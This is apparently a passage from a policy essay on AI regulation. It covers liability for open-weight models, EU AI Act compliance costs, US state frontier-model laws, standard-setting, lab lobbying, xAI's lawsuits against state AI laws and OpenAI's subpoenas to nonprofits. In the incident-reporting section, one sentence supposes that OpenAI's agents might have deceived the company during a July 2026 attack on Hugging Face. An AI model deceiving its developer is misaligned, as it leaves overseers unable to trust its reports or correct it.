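Here ω is openness, α₀ is the model's performance when the developer finishes it, and α₁ is its performance after the second firm has improved it. A closed model earns the developer a share δ of the revenue, while an open one earns it a reputation worth ε. Running the model costs c per unit of performance. The compliance cost p falls to zero once the model is open enough.

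Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.7, c is 0.1 and the revenue split is fixed, although the two firms negotiate it in the full model. A developer with a weak model, whose starting performance is 0.5, earns about 0.20 before compliance costs from an almost closed release and about 0.17 from a fully open one. A compliance cost of 0.05 lowers the closed payoff to 0.15, so the developer opens the model. A developer with a strong model, whose starting performance is 2, earns about 0.79 from the closed release and loses 0.29 from the open one, so it keeps the model almost closed despite the same cost.

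An exemption is therefore most likely to persuade developers whose models can't earn much from subscriptions. This fits Qiu and colleagues' observation that companies keep their best models closed and open weaker ones. But the formula has no term for injuries to other people, so it can help a regulator predict how many models developers would open under an exemption, though not whether the public would be better off.

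### When the developer is out of reach

American businesses also build products on open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives false health information. The local firm's liability is relatively clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled.

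If the American chatbot firm had used a Chinese model, the woman would have to deliver her lawsuit to the developer in China to sue it, which can take many months. She would then have to convince an American court that it had power over the developer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that a man who had injured his hand in New Jersey could not sue the machine's British manufacturer there, because the company had not directed its business at the state. A developer that posts a model online for the whole world could make a similar argument. Even if she won, Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. A lawyer working for a share of the damages would probably sue only the chatbot firm, unless the developer had substantial business or assets in the United States.

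Under joint liability, the firm may then have to pay the whole award for a defect it didn't create. Some states, including Texas, protect sellers from liability for a manufacturer's mistakes but remove that protection when the manufacturer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach.

This risk may not persuade the firm to choose another model. Suppose the firm saves $20,000 a year by using the free one and has a 1% chance each year of owing $500,000. Its expected liability is $5,000 a year. If it has no insurance and only $100,000 in assets, it can lose at most $100,000, so its expected loss is $1,000 a year. The woman would bear the other $400,000 of her loss.

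A compensation fund could pay people who cannot recover damages from whoever harmed them, as funds do for some vaccine injuries. Tran considers such schemes for harm that crosses borders, but doubts that rival governments would agree on one. Trout warns that a fund paid for by a flat charge, like the American oil spill fund, gives companies no reason to be careful and makes sense only alongside strict regulation. It would also be hard to charge a foreign developer that gives its model away for a national fund, because it has no sales to tax. The American businesses that use the model would have to pay instead.

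## Who can meet prior rules and who gets to write them

The firm behind the health chatbot might have to pay for a foreign developer's mistake only if someone sues, but it would have to pay to comply with prior rules before it earned anything. Frazier and Lyons expect such compliance costs to drive small firms out of the market. Whether that happens depends on how much the rules cost and which companies they bind, and Europe and the American states have made nearly opposite choices about which companies to bind.

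### What compliance costs a small firm

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. The company that sells the system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records and design it so that a person can oversee it. Before putting the system on the market, the company must also assess whether it meets these requirements.

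*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission puts the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for each system of certain kinds. A Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), gives about €29,300 per system a year. The Korean figure matches a 2021 study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, which assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop. These are forecasts, because no company has had to meet the high-risk duties yet.

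The table applies the Commission's range to companies that each sell one high-risk system.

| Annual revenue | Low estimate (€23,850) | High estimate (€40,400) |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | 11.9% of revenue | 20.2% |
| €1 million | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| €10 million | 0.24% | 0.40% |
| €10 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0004% |

The cost could put a firm with €200,000 in revenue out of business but would hardly matter to one with €10 million. A small firm with three such products would pay roughly three times as much. The CEPS study also estimated that a company without a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is about a fifth to a third of a year's revenue for a firm with €1 million in revenue, although the Act lets the smallest firms run a simplified version.

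The assumption about development costs probably makes the Act look less burdensome than it is. A small firm can build a product on someone else's model for far less than €170,000, but it would still have to test and document the result. However, a careful firm would do some of this work anyway.

The critics are therefore right about small firms that sell high-risk systems, but most small firms don't sell them. A restaurant's booking chatbot would mainly have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The health chatbot would probably be high-risk only if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If the firm sold it as a source of general information, the woman who asked about painkillers might get no more protection than the restaurant's customers.

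### Europe's relief for small firms

The AI Act makes several allowances for small firms. They get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under a regulator's supervision, and pay lower fees for outside assessments. In 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus extended some of this support to companies with up to about 750 employees. Before that, companies lost the support as soon as they passed the limit for small firms (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

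The lower maximum fines could give small firms a financial reason to ignore the rules. For breaking most of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, while the limit for a small one is whichever is less. A firm with revenue of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000, which is less than the high estimate for complying. But regulators can also order a system off the market, and a hospital or bank is unlikely to buy one without the required documents.

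The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties. Leaseurope, the trade association for leasing companies, reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products, instead of from 2 August 2026. The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that Brussels only gained time. Small firms have at least 16 more months to find the money to comply, but they will need about as much of it as before.

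Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties to document the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose systemic risk, and their developers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The training-data summary does little for the freelance medical writer, whose own site would rarely appear in it. The Commission's template requires a large developer to list only the top 10% of the websites it copied, ranked by the amount of text.

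National authorities enforce most of the Act, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Anyone can complain to a national authority, and approved consumer groups can sue on behalf of many consumers. The Act gives individuals no right to damages, so an injured person would still rely on product liability or negligence.

### Which developers the American state laws bind

California, New York and Illinois placed almost no requirements on small companies. The terms below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in a database of AI legislation; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that one chamber sent to the other.

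| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Full duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
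| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

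A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has much lighter duties. Its report on a new model must include little more than the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report critical incidents, but it would not face the main penalties for failing to do so, because those apply only to large developers.

Startups that adapt a published model are outside the laws. The definitions count the computing power that a developer itself used, so fine-tuning a frontier model on a small budget doesn't make a startup a frontier developer. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill could cover some startups that adapt published models.

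Whether open-weight developers are exempt depends on who they are. A volunteer group will never train a model on this scale. Meta and Alibaba earn far more than $500 million, so publishing a model's weights would not exempt them. Business groups cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, in opposing the revenue threshold. In a joint letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they argued that a small company can build a model as dangerous as a large one's, so the law should consider the model's risk instead of the developer's size. Governor Gavin Newsom's appointed experts on frontier AI had made the same point.

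California's legislators accepted part of the argument, acknowledging in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year. The current exemption is therefore a judgement about today's models, and it could shrink as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop.

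### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws would have helped the woman with the kidney injury. A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm from a chatbot that gave the same bad advice to thousands of patients one at a time would probably not meet that definition.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody physically, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it under these definitions only if its agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require reports of such events even without an injury.

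Injured people can't get the reports as evidence through public records requests, because all three states exempt the reports and publish only anonymised summaries. A plaintiff who wanted to know whether a lab had reported an earlier incident would have to survive a motion to dismiss and then ask in discovery.

Private people can't enforce the laws either. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while California reserves the penalties for its attorney general without an express ban. California does let employees who work on safety sue and recover legal fees if a lab punishes them for reporting a serious danger. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Members of the public can report incidents to the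 state, but officials don't have to review the reports.

The laws preserve ordinary lawsuits. Under New York's law, the new duties do not limit existing rights or remedies, and the other two laws contain similar clauses. A published framework could therefore help a plaintiff, because a lawyer can read for free what the lab promised to do and argue that it did something else.

### Who writes the standards

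Technical standards supply much of the detail behind the AI Act's requirements. Regulators must presume that a high-risk system complies if it follows the official European standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft these standards through a committee called JTC 21. Whoever writes the standard on human oversight, for example, largely decides how much oversight a company has to pay for.

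Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence on EU policy, counted 143 committee members in January 2025. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon all had people on the committee. The count shows who could spare the staff to take part, but not who won a particular argument. The group is also not neutral, and some of the consultants may have small clients.

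Experts usually join through a national standards body. Some of these bodies charge a fee, but time is likely to cost more. If an employee who costs €80,000 a year spends one day a week on drafts and meetings, that time costs €16,000 a year. One day a week is negligible for Microsoft, but it is 4% of the working time of a five-person consumer group and 10% of a two-person startup's.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, reported in 2023 that civil society organisations found the standard-setting process technical, time-consuming and dominated by industry. The EU pays for a few organisations to take part on behalf of consumers, trade unions, the environment and small businesses. They can comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies vote on the finished standard. Those bodies also consult the public on drafts, though commenting usefully on a technical standard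 takes expertise.

The committee has also affected when the law applies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have the standards first. The industry benefits from the postponement even if no member delayed the standards on purpose. Small firms benefited too, since without a standard to follow they would have had to pay lawyers to interpret the Act.

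Burnat and Davidson cite research arguing that the EU has passed part of the regulator's work to standards bodies that vendors influence. They also cite research suggesting that including civil society in audits could guard against capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials or bodies that are supposed to control it.

Under the American state laws, each lab writes its own safety framework, and the state can punish it for breaking that framework. A lab therefore has a reason to promise little. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In Illinois, auditors will check whether the lab has met the law's requirements, which include following its framework, but the law sets no standard for how safe the model must be.

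Illinois tries to keep the auditors independent. The auditing firm and the lab can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the lab chooses and pays the auditor, and it can stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. The firm must disclose its individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but the text doesn't bar auditors with conflicts from doing the work. This leaves part of the problem Ramakrishnan raised, about testers who hold shares in the labs, unsolved.

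### How the labs lobbied

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a state board, required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of what the developer spent on computing power to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the bill was amended, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

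SB 53 began as a milder bill and became milder still. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators made these changes, among others, to answer opponents' concerns:

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
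| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Critical incidents | Some categories without actual harm | Those categories only if harm results |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. It also replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

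Anthropic supported SB 53, writing to the legislature that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and would stop labs from cutting back on safety to compete. It also supported the exemption for smaller companies. A sceptic could reply that a company loses little by supporting a rule it already meets. The business groups that wanted changes called even a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

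OpenAI instead asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a lab as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill much more generous to developers, included a similar idea. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Accepting the EU's safety requirements, or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, would count as compliance. Under such a law, a lab could gain protection from its victims' lawsuits by publishing documents it had written itself. SB 315, which Illinois did enact, leaves existing remedies in place.

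The labs and their investors also spend on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

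Civil society groups also had some influence. Three nonprofits sponsored SB 53, and its supporters included trade unions, children's groups and privacy campaigners. The bill became law, but without the audits these groups wanted.

### Did the labs capture the rules?

Economists say an industry can profit from regulatory capture by weakening the rules or by making them expensive enough to keep competitors out. The state laws offer good evidence of the first and little of the second. Dropping audits and cutting penalties helped the largest labs, but raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million helped their potential competitors. If the labs had wanted to use SB 53 against small rivals, they would have fought that change. The business groups' request to judge models by risk instead of the developer's revenue came closest to burdening smaller developers, though there are legitimate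 reasons to want that.

Thresholds are therefore a good answer to the complaint that prior rules keep small developers out, at least for frontier rules. They do less to prevent regulatory capture, since exempt firms have little reason to help write the rules. Europe's high-risk rules, by contrast, bind small firms that have little say in writing the standards.

Public consultation does more to make rule-writing open than to spread influence over the rules. California's technology department must hear from academics, industry and the open-source community before it recommends new definitions. New York has created an office in its financial services department that can write further rules, and MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the change in March. Anyone can comment on proposed rules, but the labs will deal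 with the office every few months through their regular reports, and they will also pay for it. If the office cost $5 million a year and five large developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. This funding protects taxpayers and gives the office a steady income, but the office's entire budget comes from the companies it oversees.

### What licensing would change

None of these laws requires an official to approve a model before release. New York comes closest, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. But the statement covers only ownership and contact details, and the office doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. A developer that doesn't file can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.004% of a lab's revenue if it takes in $10 billion a year.

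A licence would add waiting time to the cost of compliance. Suppose a startup has $3 million in the bank, spends $250,000 a month and can't sell its product until an official approves it. A six-month review would use up half its money. A frontier lab would lose sales of the new model during the review but could keep selling the old one. If only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations needed a licence, few companies as small as this startup would have to wait, though a well-funded newcomer near the frontier still would.

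Licensing would also make regulatory capture more dangerous. Under the present state laws, a regulator that favoured the largest labs could go easy on them, but it couldn't keep a competitor's model off the market. A regulator with the power to refuse licences could, perhaps by adopting a safety test that only the established labs know how to pass. The same power would make licensing useful against a reckless lab, which could treat a $1 million penalty as a cost of business.

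The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models, because courts and regulators cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. But a licensing requirement would also apply to the developers who can least afford to wait for a licence.

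## Suits against AI laws and legal demands on critics

A company that can't stop a rule in the legislature can still ask a court to strike it down, so governing by prior rules takes lawyers as well as compliance staff. xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok, has challenged AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which Lyons criticised, was the first comprehensive state AI law. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and to disclose the risk of it. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and legislators later postponed it to 30 June 2026.

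xAI sued the attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that a duty to prevent discriminatory output would force it to make Grok express Colorado's views on race, in breach of the First Amendment. It added that the law regulated business in other states, because it applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, and that terms such as "historical discrimination" were too vague. Its equal protection argument was that the law banned differential treatment but exempted treatment meant to increase diversity.

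xAI could support its vagueness claim by quoting the defendant, Weiser, who called the bill "really problematic" in 2025. The claim about other states looks weaker, because the Supreme Court has upheld California's pork law, which also affected producers elsewhere. The free speech claim is more convincing for an essay by Grok than for a score that a bank uses to refuse a loan, because states have long regulated lending.

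On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. According to LawFuel, the federal government had never tried to invalidate a state AI law until then. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups. That argument could apply well beyond AI, since federal employment law has long prohibited some hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage one group.

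Weiser agreed to a pause before any judge had considered these arguments. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) barred him from enforcing the law, or opening an investigation, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The pause also covers any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. The order does not limit the pause to xAI, so one company's suit suspended the law for every business in the state.

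### What became of the law

Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued. It removed the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a business that uses an automated system to help decide about someone's job, loan or medical care must tell that person. If the decision goes against them, the business must explain the system's part in it within 30 days. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision where that is commercially reasonable. Individuals still can't sue under the law, and until 2030 a business usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act.

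LexBlog attributes the substance of the change to business pressure and a working group that Polis had set up, and says the suit and federal pressure influenced its speed. The bill passed by 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, with support from the state's chamber of commerce. But the companies that wanted a weaker law could also point to a federal case that Colorado might lose.

xAI's lawsuit remains open even though Colorado has rewritten the law it challenged. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, suggests that the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot. xAI has until 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules to say whether it will continue, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no request for an injunction by mid-November. If Weiser adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January.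 If the judge then ruled on 1 May, Weiser could never punish violations from before mid-May, even though the law would have been in force since 1 January.

Small businesses gained less from the rewrite than its length suggests. The new law has no exemption based on size and also applies to nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Weiser's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this promise does not bind future enforcement and that the state has not estimated compliance costs. Both complaints are fair, and businesses without a lawyer have the most reason to worry.

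### The federal task force

In an executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of 9 January, made challenging those laws the group's "sole responsibility" and quoted Trump's argument that fifty sets of rules are hardest on start-ups.

The task force can't cancel a law by itself. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must refer a state law to it, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit without waiting for this sequence. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the list was overdue when the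 Justice Department intervened. LexBlog credits the task force with the intervention, but the Justice Department's announcement names only its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions.

Start-ups may benefit if courts strike down burdensome laws, but in its first case the government supported xAI, which could easily pay its own lawyers. Investors valued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, at more than $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public in June.

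Federal support has not always been enough to block a state AI law. Minnesota legislators voted 197 to one to ban AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued in late July, days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department supported it (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The judge refused to block the ban. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026), the judge reasoned that a company that feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue.

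xAI also failed to suspend a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, which could tell the freelance medical writer something about how a lab had used work like hers. In Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief on the side of transparency laws, according to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

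The government has also taken xAI's side against a civil society group. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, which lets private parties sue, for running gas turbines without a permit at a Mississippi power plant near homes and schools. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre matters to the military and that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary (Daly and Condon, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*, 2026). In October it asked the judge to declare that the suit can't continue over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). The judge had not ruled by late October. If courts accept that argument, a private right of action in a federal AI law would be much weaker, because an administration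 friendly to a lab could end the case.

### Trade groups and small challengers

Most companies can sue through a trade group instead of in their own name. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has challenged many state laws that make social media companies check users' ages or get parents' consent, with mixed results. Federal judges permanently blocked such laws in Arkansas and Ohio in spring 2025. That August, the Supreme Court declined to stop Mississippi from enforcing its law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In September, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of its limits on "addictive" feeds for children.

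These cases are likely to matter for chatbots. Colorado's new chatbot law, which also takes effect in January 2027, requires operators to estimate users' ages. A challenge to it would raise many of the same questions, as well as whether a chatbot's output is speech at all, which Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case.

Small companies also have something to gain from these suits. After the Supreme Court's order on Mississippi's law, the small social network Bluesky blocked users in the state because it lacked the staff to comply and could have faced fines of up to $10,000 per user. Facebook and YouTube stayed. Bluesky had not joined NetChoice's suit, and the trial judge's earlier order had protected only NetChoice's members, so a small firm outside the group would have had to pay for its own case.

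Some individuals have won such cases. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies with AI, sued over a California law against deceptive election videos, and a federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down the next year. Lorie Smith, who ran a one-woman web design business, persuaded the Supreme Court in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that Colorado could not make her create wedding websites for same-sex couples. xAI relies on that decision in its complaint. Public interest law firms represented both Kohls and Smith without charge. Small speakers can get this help only if their case interests a donor or an organisation, and the nonprofits that sue over chatbots choose their clients in a similar way.

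### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Litigation can also draw in people who have not sued anyone. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its plan to become a more conventional business. OpenAI (2025) alleged in counterclaims filed in April 2025 that Musk had made it his project "to take down OpenAI". It then sent subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to nonprofits that had criticised it.

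OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups in its lawsuit with Musk, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*. Six had no part in the case, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. The seven included the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored California's SB 53. OpenAI wanted donor information and every message mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. It served one subpoena on Encode and another on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, personally (Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home while legislators were still considering SB 53. Calvin wrote that OpenAI had demanded private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

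The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, received its subpoena on 19 August. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, reported that its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. By Johnston's account in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, the group was hurt less by the cost of legal advice than by insurers, who refused to cover it after reading about the subpoena. At the $525 an hour in the patent lawyers' survey, a group like this would pay a lawyer $10,500 for twenty hours to read the demand and write an objection, and $52,500 for a hundred hours to review old emails.

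OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its new critics, and that delivery by a sheriff was standard. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only asked for consistency with other standards.

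Part of this defence is reasonable. If Musk had been secretly paying OpenAI's critics, that would have been relevant to the counterclaims. The questions about Meta also had some basis, because OpenAI said in a filing that August that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about his bid to buy OpenAI. But OpenAI didn't need a critic's messages to legislators about a safety bill to find out who funded the critic. The groups denied having taken Musk's money, and Johnston said OpenAI could have simply asked.

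Calvin sent a written objection and said in October 2025 that OpenAI had never replied. Under federal court rules, once a recipient objects, the side that wants the documents must ask a judge to order their release. If it doesn't, the demand lapses in practice, but the recipient has usually paid for legal advice by then. It isn't clear how the other groups' subpoenas ended.

### Do laws against silencing suits help?

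A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a weak suit brought to punish or silence a critic. Most American states have laws against such suits. Suppose the woman with the kidney injury posts an account of what the chatbot told her, and the chatbot's maker sues her for defamation. In California she can ask the judge to strike the claim at the start. She must show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, and the firm must then show that it has a reasonable chance of winning. Discovery normally stops until the judge rules. If the judge strikes the claim, the firm pays her legal fees, so a lawyer might take her case even though she would collect no damages.

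A federal judge in San Francisco applied this law in March 2024 when he dismissed a suit by X, Musk's social network, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research critical of it. He wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X had also sued another critic, Media Matters, in a federal court in Texas, where federal judges don't apply the state's version of the law. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Media Matters had spent about $15 million on legal fees fighting Musk and his allies.

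Anti-SLAPP laws, which protect people from lawsuits meant to silence them, don't ordinarily cover a subpoena like OpenAI's. California's law lets a defendant ask a court to strike a claim, but OpenAI made no claim against Encode or the Midas Project. A few laws cover certain subpoenas. Washington, D.C.'s, for example, lets anonymous speakers resist demands for their identity. The EU's 2024 directive provides for early dismissal and can make the claimant pay the costs, but it also applies to people who have been sued, and only in cases with a cross-border element.

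Federal rules also require the sender of a subpoena to avoid imposing an undue burden, and a judge can order a sender who doesn't to pay. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the First Amendment can protect a campaign's internal messages from an opponent's discovery requests. This would help a nonprofit protect strategy emails between colleagues more than messages to journalists, and the nonprofit would still need a lawyer who knows the case. Legislators could close much of the gap by making a company pay a nonprofit's costs whenever a judge narrows or cancels a demand about the nonprofit's advocacy.

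### What a state, a lab and a nonprofit can spend

xAI paid a fee of $405 to file its case against Colorado, and a nonprofit would pay the same. The remaining costs affect them very differently. The table assumes that a constitutional case costs each side $2 million through an appeal, and the annual resources are also illustrative.

| Party | Annual resources | Cost of one case |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $10 billion | 0.02% |
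| State attorney general's office | $100 million | 2% |
| Advocacy nonprofit | $1 million | 200% |

A state can afford many cases, and its lawyers are already on staff. Colorado filed or joined 80 suits against the Trump administration between January 2025 and September 2026, often with other states that share the work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* (2026). But a state that loses a constitutional challenge to one of its laws normally has to pay the winner's lawyers, while a state that wins can recover its costs only if the challenge was frivolous. If Colorado had a 40% chance of losing, its expected cost would be $2.8 million and xAI's would be $1.2 million.

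The same rule makes it possible for people like Kohls to find a lawyer, so abolishing it would hurt small challengers most. The Supreme Court weakened it in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), which denied legal fees to drivers who had won a temporary order against a Virginia law that the state then repealed. A state can now avoid paying a challenger's legal fees by repealing a legally doubtful law before a final judgment. xAI could absorb the loss of its fees, but a lawyer who had represented a small business for two years might not be able to.

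AI may change these costs. *OpenAI #15*, Zvi's collection of reactions to the subpoenas, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond warning that labs will soon have exclusive access to fleets of AI lawyers, and that court cases could become contests over computing power. Cheaper legal work would also help the recipient of a subpoena, since a one-person nonprofit could use a chatbot to sort its emails and draft an objection. But it would have to trust the chatbot's maker with its private messages, and the maker might be the company that sent the subpoena.
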